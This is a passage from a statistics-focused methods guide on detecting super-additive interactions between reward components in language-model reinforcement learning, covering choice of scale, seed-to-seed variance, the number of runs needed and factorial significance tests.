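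Under the log-odds baseline, two rewards don't interact if each changes the odds by the same factor whether the other is on or off. The baseline never predicts a rate outside 0 to 100%, and the test result is the same whether we count harmful answers or safe ones. It is also linked to training theory, because under the ideal-model formula, effects on the log-odds add exactly if a prompt has only two possible responses.

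That link weakens when the metric is an average over different prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a harmful rate of 10% and half have a rate of 90%, and each reward divides the odds by 3 on every prompt. The average rate is then 50% with neither reward, 39.3% with either one and 25.6% with both. Adding the log-odds effects calculated from those averages predicts 29.5%, so the two rewards together look better than expected, although they don't interact on any prompt. Percentage points and ratios don't have this problem. If each reward halves the rate on every prompt, it also halves the average.

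Pharmacologists use a fourth baseline, Loewe additivity, which starts from the idea that a drug combined with itself should show no synergy. In training, the dose would be a reward's weight, and the question would be whether adding B achieves more than increasing the weight on A. Suppose A and B respond to weight in the same way, and doubling the weight on either one lowers the harmful rate to 12%. Loewe additivity then predicts 12% for the pair, so a rate of 8% would indicate synergy. Testing this requires extra runs at several weights and an algorithm or mixture in which the weight matters, since GRPO's normalization cancels the weight of a reward used alone.

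Tang and colleagues recount that researchers meeting at Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 agreed to stop arguing over the right model and to write "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" instead of just "synergy". The name isn't always enough, so reporting the formula too avoids confusion. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, a study of two plants, calculates its "Bliss" prediction as the first effect plus the second minus the control. That is the additive baseline, which would predict 20 + 20 − 40 = 0% harmful answers in the example above.

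### Interactions that rescaling can remove

A driver covering 100 km saves 30 minutes by going at 50 km/h instead of 40, but only about 14 minutes by going at 70 instead of 60. The two increases are the same size when the trip is measured by speed, but not when it is measured by time. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use this example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* to show how an interaction can appear or disappear when the scale changes.

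The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus had made the point about memory experiments in *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978). He imagined that the share of correct answers fell faster over time in one learning condition than in another. This would not show that people forget faster in that condition, because the share of correct answers is only an indicator of how much information they have retained, and nobody knows the exact relationship between the two. Loftus tried four possible relationships, in all of which more information meant more correct answers. When he converted the share of correct answers into information, the interaction remained under two of them, disappeared under one and reversed under the other.

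An interaction is removable if an order-preserving rescaling of the scores makes the effects additive. For two rewards, such a rescaling exists whenever each reward's effect has the same sign whether the other is on or off. If a reward helps in one setting and hurts in the other, the interaction is a crossover, and no order-preserving rescaling can remove it. In the dense-reward study, for example, reusing samples raised accuracy with the dense reward and lowered it without.

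A crossover also matters more for decisions, because whether to use one reward at all then depends on the other. But Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn that accepting only crossovers would overlook interesting and important interactions. They also advise against removing an interaction by switching to a scale that is hard to interpret. For example, a cube root might make the effects additive, but it would rarely be a good basis for interpretation unless the outcome was a volume.

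The earlier example of 60, 64, 63 and 70 percent correct shows how little "removable" can mean in practice. Both rewards help in both settings, so a suitable rescaling exists. But the usual baselines all predict nearly the same score for the pair:

| Baseline | Predicted M11 | Observed M11 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 67.0 | 70 |
| Ratio of correct answers | 67.2 | 70 |
| Ratio of wrong answers | 66.7 | 70 |
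| Log-odds | 66.9 | 70 |

These effects would be additive only if accuracy x were measured on a scale like −1/x^7.3, which nobody would choose. The choice of scale matters most when rewards have large effects or scores are near 0 or 100%. Otherwise, different scales mostly give similar results.

An interaction is borderline between the two types when a reward has an effect in one setting and none in the other. Strictly speaking, rescaling can't remove such an interaction either. However, Wagenmakers and colleagues note that a statistically non-significant effect isn't evidence of no effect, especially when a task is so easy or so hard that differences barely show. They examined 66 significant interactions between pairs of factors in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and classified only four as clear crossovers. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) introduces a statistical procedure for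 judging whether an interaction is removable. According to its abstract, no such procedure existed before.

### Ceilings, floors and thresholds

A reward's full effect can't be measured when the score has little room to rise. Suppose a model scores 90% when trained with neither reward and 97% with either one alone. The additive prediction for both together is 104%, so the interaction contrast will be −4 percentage points or lower even if the model trained with both answers everything correctly.

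Switching to log-odds avoids the impossible prediction, but a harder test would be more informative. Log-odds predict 99.1% for the pair, or about four wrong answers on a test of 500 questions. Two wrong answers would look super-additive and eight would look sub-additive, so the result depends on a handful of questions. If there are no wrong answers, the log-odds are infinite.

Pass/fail scoring can produce interactions of either sign from gains that are perfectly additive. Suppose the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each reward raises the average quality by 1, and the pair raises it by 2. A test then passes every attempt above a fixed bar:

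| Bar, relative to the average with neither reward | M00 | M10 | M01 | M11 | Contrast, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above (hard test) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% | +20.5 |
| 1 above | 15.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 0 |
| level (easy test) | 50.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | −20.5 |

The four models are the same in every row. On the hard test, each reward alone moves few attempts over the bar but leaves many just below it, so adding the second reward moves many more over. On the easy test, the first reward has already moved most attempts over, so the second can add few. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) describes the general problem that two additive effects can look like an interaction when the measure is nonlinear.

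Tasks with many steps have a built-in threshold. If a task takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 10.7% of tasks, assuming that mistakes are independent. Suppose either reward alone raises the accuracy per step to 85% and both together raise it to 90%, so their effects on per-step accuracy are additive. The completion rates are then 19.7% with either reward and 34.9% with both, a contrast of +6.2 points. Those extra points benefit anyone who needs completed tasks, but they aren't evidence that one reward helped the model learn from the other.

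When scores are at or near the minimum, a reward can appear to have no effect on its own. For example, a model might solve none of 100 problems when trained with neither reward, with only A, or with only B, but solve five when trained with both. The two rewards may depend on each other, or each may produce an improvement too small to solve any problem by itself. Scoring partial progress, or testing on problems of varied difficulty, would help distinguish these explanations.

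### Rewards, held-out metrics and composites

Training logs already contain reward scores, but a contrast in reward may not match a contrast in quality, because a reward can rise when the model learns to exploit it. The logged totals also measure different things, since a run with only A logs A's score and a run with both logs the sum. Comparing rewards therefore requires scoring all four cells the same way, preferably on prompts that the models did not train on.

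The units of a reward are often arbitrary too. Developers commonly train reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Suppose all responses in the same cell get the same score, and the scores for the four cells are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The interaction contrast in scores is zero. But people would prefer responses from the four cells to those from the first cell 50%, 73.1%, 73.1% and 88.1% of the time, which gives a contrast of −8.1 percentage points.

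The same issue affects response length. If a model writes 400 tokens with neither reward, 200 with either and 100 with both, the two rewards together cut 300 tokens, less than the 400 their separate cuts add up to. In ratios there is no interaction, because each reward halves the length with or without the other. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, simulates 1,000 observations of an outcome whose logarithm is additive by construction. A test on the logarithm finds no interaction, but a test on the raw values finds a significant one. Domingue et al. (2022) trace many such problems to a mismatch between how an outcome behaves and what the statistical model assumes.

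A composite outcome combines several metrics, and its weights can decide the sign. For a weighted average, the contrast of the composite is the weighted average of the separate contrasts. In this invented example, the pair is super-additive for correctness and sub-additive for honesty:

| Outcome | M00 | M10 | M01 | M11 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, % | 60 | 64 | 63 | 70 | +3 |
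| Honest answers, % | 50 | 56 | 55 | 59 | −2 |
| Composite, 50% correctness | 55 | 60 | 59 | 64.5 | +0.5 |
| Composite, 30% correctness | 53 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 62.3 | −0.5 |

The sign changes when correctness has 40% of the weight. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could report either sign. In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, where the contrasts were −0.78 for completeness and +3.07 for accuracy, a composite would be super-additive unless completeness had at least about 80% of the weight.

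Combining two metrics into one can create an interaction that neither metric has. Suppose A raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 70% without affecting safety, and B raises the share of safe answers from 80% to 90% without affecting correctness. If the two qualities are independent, the share of answers that are both correct and safe is 48% with neither component, 56% with A alone, 54% with B alone and 63% with both. This is an interaction of +1 percentage point, because adding the separate gains of A and B to the baseline would give 62%. Reporting each metric separately shows that the interaction comes from combining them.

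### Choosing a scale before the results

The choice of scale should depend on the decision to be made. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company testing a mentoring programme to reduce quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote workers in ratios and log-odds. If the company wants to keep as many employees as possible now, it should mentor the on-site workers. If it expects their high quitting rate to be temporary, log-odds may be a better guide to where mentoring will help later.

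Percentage points are the natural scale for harmful answers when each answer does about the same damage and the number of risky prompts is roughly fixed. If the concern is an attacker who keeps trying until the model complies, the average number of attempts needed is a better scale. Suppose the harmful rate is 40% with neither reward, 20% with either one alone, and 8% with both. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs an average of 2.5, 5, and 12.5 attempts respectively. Each reward alone adds 2.5 attempts and the pair adds 10, for a contrast of +5, so the effects are super-additive on this scale. They are sub-additive in percentage points, because the pair lowers the harmful rate by 32 points, while the separate reductions sum to 40.

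Researchers who want to predict the effect on another model need a scale on which effects stay stable across models, and they can only identify it by testing several models. A good fit on one scale doesn't establish how the rewards work. Tang and colleagues treat their baselines as ways to find drug combinations worth investigating, not as evidence of how the drugs work.

They also describe a tendency to favour whichever baseline predicts the smallest combined effect, since that makes synergy easier to find. Writing down the outcome metric, the formula and any composite weights before training prevents this. It also helps to check then whether the scale leaves room for a super-additive result. If pilot runs suggest that each reward alone will remove half of the harmful answers, the additive prediction is that both together will remove all of them, and a test in percentage points cannot show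 a larger effect.

Researchers should publish all four cell means, whatever scale they choose. VanderWeele and Knol recommend this because ratios calculated separately within each group leave out information. Readers told only that B halved harmful answers without A and cut them by 60% with A can't calculate the contrast in percentage points, but they could calculate it on every scale discussed here if they had the four rates (40%, 20%, 20% and 8%). If more than one scale is defensible, Rohrer and Arslan advise showing the results on each.

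## Variation between training runs and how many seeds are needed

Two runs of the same training recipe rarely end with the same score. If a cell's score changes by several points when only the seed changes, an interaction contrast of +3 may be due to chance, whatever scale is used. The contrast combines four cell means, so it includes noise from all four. The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest interaction the experimenter wants to detect.

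### Where the noise comes from

The training seed fixes the order of the training data and the random draws that select the model's responses. In reinforcement learning, small random differences between runs can grow, because a good response that the model happens to sample early becomes more probable, which changes what the model samples later.

Evaluation adds its own noise, because a model that samples its answers can answer the same question differently each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine trained models 20 times each on three maths tests. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so a single question moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The reported standard deviations are 5 to 15 points, but the upper figures are probably ranges from lowest to highest score, since independent answers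 to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, one evaluation on such a test is nearly useless for measuring small effects, and the paper recommends averaging at least ten. None of the models were retrained, so these figures don't include variation from the training seed.

Hardware can also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, its score on the 30-question test varied by up to 8 points, so all four cells should use the same hardware and software.

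The choice of test questions also adds noise, because a different set of 500 would give a different score. Finally, an AI judge makes mistakes. If it fails 10% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones in every cell, every measured effect shrinks by a fifth, so a true contrast of +3 is measured as +2.4.

Some errors by judge models are systematic, and more data won't average them out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used a judge model to check the grammar of Greek answers. A software bug put a stray marker before one fine-tuned model's answers, which led the judge to mark otherwise correct answers as failures. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss from fine-tuning into a gain.

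A systematic error doesn't always affect the interaction. Suppose a judge scores long answers too highly, and reward B makes answers longer by the same amount with or without A. This inflates M01 and M11 equally, which distorts the main effect of B but cancels out of the interaction contrast, M11 − M10 − M01 + M00. The contrast is wrong only if B changes the judge's error by a different amount when A is present.

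Repeated judging helps with random errors, and a second method can reveal systematic ones. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, sorted failed programs into those that were wrong and those that ran out of time or memory. They then re-ran the second group with 100 times the time limit, used a judge model's majority vote to classify the programs that still failed, and reviewed disagreements by hand. This moved 5% to 32% of the group into the "wrong" category, but the ranking of the rewards they were comparing didn't change.

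### What more evaluation can reduce

Suppose a cell has n training runs. Each trained model answers Q questions K times, and a judge scores each answer J times. If the sources of noise are independent, the variance of the cell mean is

σ_T²/n + σ_Q²/Q + σ_TQ²/(nQ) + σ_A²/(nQK) + σ_J²/(nQKJ)

| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| σ_T²/n | the training seed's effect on the overall score | only more training runs |
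| σ_Q²/Q | differences in difficulty between questions | only more questions |
| σ_TQ²/(nQ) | a run's luck on particular questions | more runs or questions |
| σ_A²/(nQK) | sampling of answers | more runs, questions or answers |
| σ_J²/(nQKJ) | the judge's random errors | any of these, or more judgements per answer |

The second term mostly cancels out of an interaction contrast, because a hard set of questions lowers all four means if every cell is tested on the same set. However, two rewards may interact more on some questions than on others, and more training runs won't reduce the error from testing only 500 questions. This error matters if the claim is about maths problems in general rather than one particular test.

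For a numerical example, let σ_T be 1 point and the test have 500 questions. The variance from answer sampling, σ_A², is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is the chance of a correct answer. For a model that gets 60% right it can't exceed 0.24, so take 0.12. Without a judge, and ignoring a run's luck on particular questions, the standard error of the contrast is:

| Training runs per cell | Answers per question | Standard error, points |
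|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.24 |
| 3 | unlimited | 1.15 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.73 |

Going from one answer to four is usually worthwhile, because evaluation takes much less compute than training. Beyond 16, extra answers add almost nothing, and only more training runs help.

From here on, σ means the standard deviation of scores across runs in the same cell, all evaluated the same way. It includes the effect of the training seed and any remaining evaluation noise. An experimenter can measure it directly by repeating a run.

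### How much runs differ in practice

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written examples, rather than reinforcement learning. After weeks of comparing datasets and recipes, they repeated one configuration with new seeds:

| Seed | Average score, % | Logic score, % | Answers not in the requested format | Length of reasoning, words |
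|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The average score had a range of 7.7 points across seeds and a standard deviation of 4.4. The range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The usual error bar for their 1,000-question test, ±3.4 points, did not include this variation because it covers only the choice of questions. One accuracy effect remained, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. It was smaller than the range between seeds, but they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of two.

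Only some measures were unstable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning varied little. The σ for accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the σ for honesty or brevity, even in the same runs.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, repeated their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times on an 8-billion-parameter model. For each run, they fitted a curve to the share of held-out maths problems solved and estimated the level at which it would flatten out. That ceiling was about 0.61 and varied by about ±0.02 between runs. They used this variation as the error margin when comparing the recipe with leave-one-out variants, which took 16,000 GPU-hours each. Using one margin for all the comparisons avoids repeating each variant, and is sensible if the variants are as stable as the full recipe. However, an interaction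 calculated from four single runs has twice the standard deviation of one run, so a margin of ±0.02 on each run becomes ±0.04 on the interaction.

With small differences between rewards, the seed can decide which one looks best. This happened in the search-agent study by Jayadas and colleagues, where both partial-credit rewards paid for overlapping words and one also paid a little for a correctly formatted answer with no overlap. The percentages of exact answers on held-out tests, using each run's best checkpoint up to step 180, were:

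| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap and format | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 1.5 |
| Overlap only | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 1.9 |
| Exact answer | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 2.7 |

A researcher who trained with only seed 42 or only seed 43 would have chosen the reward with the format component, while one who trained with only seed 44 would have chosen overlap alone. Training length also affects the comparison. When Jayadas and colleagues included the later checkpoints of the longer runs, overlap alone had the higher average, 31.8% to 31.5%.

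Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested an additional reward directly. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on puzzles about the order of people or things, with each puzzle worded in several ways. One reward paid for correct answers. The other paid for giving the same answer to different wordings. The outcome metric was the percentage of puzzles to which the model gave the same answer in two wordings:

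| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 82.8 | 81.5 |
| Correctness and agreement | 84.6 | 81.7 |

In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, the agreement reward added 1.8 points at one seed and 0.2 at the other. Changing the seed moved the score by 1.3 points without the agreement reward and by nearly 3 with it. The 95% interval for the first gain, 1.4 to 2.3 points, accounts only for evaluation noise. With over 20,000 pairs of puzzles, they could measure the difference between two particular models precisely, but they couldn't tell whether the reward had caused it.

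In an earlier version, the agreement reward had no effect on training. Each of the model's four answers to a prompt was yes or no, so the combined reward took at most two values within a group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then gave the same advantages with or without the agreement reward. Two such runs with different seeds still ended 2.2 points apart. In each run, only about 30 of the 600 training steps contained answers that disagreed, and the model learned nothing from the others, so chance differences in a few samples could affect the result.

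An effect can also be much larger than the spread between seeds. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do machine learning projects. They rewarded one version only for the final result, and the other also for individual actions that fitted a known solution. Over three seeds, average success was 47.9% without the extra reward and 68.7% with it. On tasks from new data sources or with new prediction targets, the gap was much smaller, 43.0% against 48.0%. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the differences between seeds reflect only variation in reinforcement learning. Also repeating the supervised stage could add the kind of spread that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found.

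Smaller spreads occur too. In Jiang and Zhai's two runs with the inert agreement reward, accuracy on the original wordings was 87.6% and 87.9%. In their preregistered study, Singh and colleagues measured an interaction with 24 seeds, and its interval implies a σ of about 1.2 points, not counting any noise that cancelled because the cells shared seeds. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* showed that rescaling one reward can raise σ from a fraction of a point to more than 20 points. No single value of σ is safe to assume for every experiment, and σ may differ even among the four cells of one experiment.

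### The cost of an interaction

With n runs per cell, each cell mean has variance σ²/n. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four cell means. Variances add even when the means are subtracted, so the contrast has variance 4σ²/n and standard error 2σ/√n. A main effect is the average of two cell means minus the average of the other two. Halving each mean multiplies its variance by 1/4, so the main effect has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n.

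The same runs therefore measure an interaction half as precisely as a main effect. Precision improves with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes 4 times as many runs as detecting the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error must also be halved, which takes another factor of 4, or 16 times as many runs in all.

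In the example with cell means of 60, 64, 63 and 70, the main effect of A is 5.5 points and the interaction contrast is 3. Detecting the interaction therefore takes about 13 times as many runs as detecting the main effect, since 4 × (5.5/3)² ≈ 13.

To plan an experiment, choose the smallest interaction worth detecting, δ, and the power, which is the chance of detecting it if it exists. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimated contrast has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 90% power, δ itself has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out. So δ must equal 3.24 × 2σ/√n, and solving for n gives

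n = 4 · ((z_α/2 + z_β) · σ / δ)² runs per cell

with z_α/2 = 1.96 and z_β = 1.28. If σ is 1 point and δ is 2, this gives 10.5, so the experiment needs 11 runs per cell, or 44 in total.

Detecting an interaction takes 21 runs per cell, or 84 in total, if σ is 4.4, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, and δ is 6.3, the size of one of the larger effects they studied. They calculated that comparing just two configurations at that effect size would take about 11 runs each, which was more than they could run. The interaction test needs nearly twice as many runs per cell and has four cells instead of two.

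| Interaction to detect | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 3 | 12 |
| 3σ | 5 | 20 |
| 2σ | 11 | 44 |
| 1.5σ | 19 | 76 |
| σ | 43 | 172 |
| 0.5σ | 169 | 676 |

Accepting 80% power cuts these numbers by about a quarter. The formula assumes that σ is known, and estimating it from the same runs adds roughly one run per cell.

The table also shows that the number of runs needed depends heavily on σ. Detecting the 3-point interaction in the example takes 5 runs per cell if σ is 1 point and 91 if σ is 4.4 points. Lowering σ, for example by fixing an unstable learning rate or sampling more answers per question, may take less compute than adding runs. With three runs per cell, a common choice in published work, an experiment has 90% power only for interactions of at least 3.7σ.

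Adding a third reward requires few extra runs because a full factorial uses every run to estimate every pairwise interaction. Testing a single pair takes 44 runs, and testing all three pairs together takes 48, with six in each of the eight cells. Testing the three pairs in separate experiments would take 132.

### Using the same seeds in every cell

If all four cells use the same seeds, each seed provides one complete interaction contrast. Suppose seed 43 happens to put the training data in an unhelpful order. That lowers the score in all four cells, and the loss cancels out. If the correlation between the scores of any two cells across seeds is ρ, the standard error of the contrast becomes

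2σ·√(1 − ρ) / √n

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed.

Results from Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the benefit of matching seeds can vary a lot. In their study, runs with the same seed saw the data in the same order. Seed 43 did poorly with both overlap rewards, and the differences between the two rewards were 0.9, 0.9 and −1.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the seeds had been unrelated, the spread of scores under each reward would imply a standard deviation of 2.4. Matching barely helped when comparing overlap alone with exact answers. Those differences were 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1, compared with 3.3 for unrelated seeds. Both comparisons are rough because there were only three seeds.

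Matching seeds across cells can't remove all the noise because the cells soon diverge. After a few updates, models trained on different rewards assign different probabilities to the same responses, so the same random numbers produce different text. The training questions still come in the same order in every cell, but the chance variation in sampled responses is no longer shared.

Shared seeds don't create extra replicates. Twelve runs with three shared seeds give three contrasts, and tests suited to few runs must account for this. Using only one shared seed gives one contrast and doesn't show how much that contrast would vary across seeds. The seed may happen to work well for one combination of rewards and very badly for another.

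### Why three seeds say little about σ

Choosing the number of runs requires a value for σ, the standard deviation between runs, and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. The three scores that Kirouane and Petrocheilos obtained give an estimate of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting an interaction of 6.3 points would take 21 runs per cell if σ were 4.4, but 6 at the lower end of the interval and 813 at the upper end.

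More runs narrow the interval. If scores follow a bell curve with the same σ in every cell, the limits are these multiples of the estimate:

| Runs used to estimate σ | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in one cell | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 in one cell | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 in one cell | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 3 in each of four cells | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 5 in each of four cells | 0.74 | 1.5 |

Pooling the spread within all four cells therefore estimates the variation between runs about as well as running one cell ten times, and it uses runs that the experiment needs anyway. Other researchers can reuse this information only if papers publish each run's score. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses three seeds for most configurations but reports only the averages in its main results.

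Pooling is misleading if some cells are much noisier than others. In Lu and Jiang's experiment, final accuracy varied about three times as much between seeds with all three rewards as with the accuracy reward alone. When cells differ this much, the noisy cells should get more runs. Suppose σ is 1 point in three cells and 4 in the cell with both rewards. Dividing 28 runs equally gives a standard error of 1.65 for the contrast. Giving 16 runs to the noisy cell and 4 to each of the others lowers it to 1.32.

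### Runs that collapse

Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that their three scores look like two normal runs and one failure rather than ordinary scatter. The mean was 73.8, which was not close to any of the three scores, and the median was 76.2. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but even rare failures have a large effect.

Suppose the standard deviation σ is 1 point among normal runs, and one run in ten collapses and loses 8 points. The overall standard deviation is then √(1 + 8² × 0.1 × 0.9) = 2.6 points. Detecting an interaction of 2 points therefore takes about 72 runs per cell instead of 11.

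In a small experiment, collapsed runs may be absent or may badly distort the result. With three runs in each of the four cells, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 12 collapses. One collapse lowers its cell mean by 2.7 points. This lowers the interaction contrast by 2.7 points if the run used both rewards or neither. If the run used only one, the contrast rises by 2.7 points, which can make the two rewards look synergistic when they are not.

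Leaving out the failed runs isn't always right either. If only the combination of A and B makes training collapse, the collapses are part of that combination's effect. The mean over all runs estimates the average result of a single attempt. The mean over successful runs is more relevant to a developer who would notice a collapse and start again, though the comparison should then include the compute used by the failed attempts. Researchers can report both means, along with the number of collapses in each cell, but they need to define a collapse before seeing the results and apply the same rule everywhere. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a run a failure only when it doesn't fit the pattern they expected.

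It also helps to check why a run scored poorly. The run at seed 43, for example, left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from formatting rather than reasoning. Scoring formatting and reasoning separately would show which one the rewards affect.

### Replicating on smaller models

At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the 44 runs needed to detect an interaction of 2σ would take 704,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' whole study, one of the largest of its kind, used a little over 400,000. A full run of the 0.8-billion-parameter search agent cost Jayadas and colleagues $120 to $140, so 44 such runs would cost about $6,000. The pooled σ in their table is about 2 points, so 44 runs would be enough to detect an interaction of about 4 points.

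The interaction in a small model may differ from the one in the larger model of interest. Zheng and colleagues rewarded models for programs that passed tests, and varied how efficient a program had to be to pass. With a 32-billion-parameter model, stricter tests led to fewer slow programs but more wrong ones on hard problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this trade-off already appeared on problems of medium difficulty. They report that these results held across seeds at both sizes. A small-model experiment on medium problems would therefore have found a conflict that the larger model did not have on those problems. Choosing problems that are about equally hard for each model reduces this risk.

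Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better with little compute fall behind with more. Small batches, for example, led early in training and then levelled off lower. They also found that the value of a component can depend on the recipe and the model. Calculating the final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe. In the final recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a much larger one, so a test on the smaller model alone would have suggested leaving it out.

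Training the full-size model for less time avoids switching models, but it also shrinks the interaction. If cutting training to a quarter also cut the interaction to a quarter, the same power would require 16 times as many runs and four times the total compute.

One compromise is to run many seeds on a small model and then a few runs of each of the four cells on the large model. Suppose the small model gives a contrast of +4 with a standard error of 0.6. With three large-model runs per cell and a σ of 1 point, the large model's contrast has a standard error of 1.15. A result near +4 would support the claim that the interaction carries over, and a result near zero would count strongly against an effect of that size. A result of +2 would leave open whether the interaction is weaker in the large model or the difference is due to chance variation between runs.

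## Statistical tests for super-additivity

Once the runs are finished, a test compares the interaction contrast with the amount by which it would vary by chance. Take 16 runs, four in each cell, each with its own training seed:

| Cell | Scores of the four runs, % | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| M00 | 58, 59, 61, 62 | 60 |
| M10 | 62, 63, 65, 66 | 64 |
| M01 | 61, 62, 64, 65 | 63 |
| M11 | 68, 69, 71, 72 | 70 |

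The contrast is 70 − 64 − 63 + 60 = 3 points. The four scores in each cell are 2 and 1 points below the cell mean and 1 and 2 points above it. Their squared deviations sum to 10, and dividing by 4 − 1 gives a variance of 3.33, so σ is about 1.83. The standard error of the contrast, 2σ/√n, is also about 1.83 when n is 4.

The test statistic is t = 3/1.83 = 1.64, with 12 degrees of freedom (16 scores minus four estimated cell means). If the two rewards did not interact, a t at least this far from zero would occur about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). The 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 7.0, so the data are consistent with anything from slight sub-additivity to strong super-additivity.

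The same 16 runs give strong evidence that reward A helps. Its main effect is 5.5 points, with a standard error of 0.91 (t = 6.0, p < 0.001).

### The same test as a regression and an analysis of variance

Most software runs this test as a regression:

score = b0 + b1·A + b2·B + b3·A·B + error

The product A·B is the interaction term. The coefficients depend on the numbers that stand for "off" and "on":

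| Term | Coefficient, 0/1 coding | Standard error | t | Coefficient, −1/+1 coding | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60 | 0.91 | | 64.25 | 0.46 | |
| A | 4 | 1.29 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 0.46 | 6.02 |
| B | 3 | 1.29 | 2.32 | 2.25 | 0.46 | 4.93 |
| A·B | 3 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.64 |

With 0/1 coding, the coefficient of A is its simple effect with B off, and the coefficient of the product is the interaction contrast. With −1/+1 coding, the coefficient of A is half its main effect, and the coefficient of the product is a quarter of the contrast. Both codings give the same t-statistic for the interaction but not for A, because they test different effects of A. Reading 0.75 as the interaction understates it by a factor of four, and reading 4 as the main effect of A is also wrong. Coding "off" as −1/2 and "on" as +1/2 avoids both mistakes, because the coefficients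 are then the main effects of A and B (5.5 and 4.5) and the interaction contrast (3).

A two-way analysis of variance splits the variation among the 16 scores by source:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121 | 1 | 121 | 36.3 | below 0.001 |
| B | 81 | 1 | 81 | 24.3 | below 0.001 |
| Interaction | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| Runs within cells | 40 | 12 | 3.33 | | |

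F is a source's mean square divided by the mean square for runs within cells. The interaction's F of 2.7 is 1.64 squared, so this is the same test as before. F has no sign, so a large value would be equally consistent with super-additive and sub-additive rewards, and you have to look at the cell means to tell which it is.

Regression usually treats the errors as random draws from a large population. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) shows that, for full factorial experiments, regression leads to the same inferences as an approach that treats only the assignment of treatments to units as random.

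### When some cells are noisier than others

The standard error above pools the spread of all four cells. If one combination of rewards makes training less stable, each cell can keep its own variance s²:

standard error = √(s00²/n00 + s10²/n10 + s01²/n01 + s11²/n11)

degrees of freedom = (sum of the four s²/n terms)² / (sum of each term squared and divided by its n − 1)

This changes nothing on the example data, because the cells have equal spreads. If the runs with both rewards had instead scored 64, 67, 73 and 76, they would have the same mean but three times the spread. The standard error would rise to 3.16 with or without pooling the variances, since every cell has four runs. But without pooling, the degrees of freedom would fall from 12 to 5.1, because most of the noise would come from one cell whose variance is estimated from only four runs. The 95% interval would be −5.1 to 11.1, compared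 with −3.9 to 9.9 with pooling.

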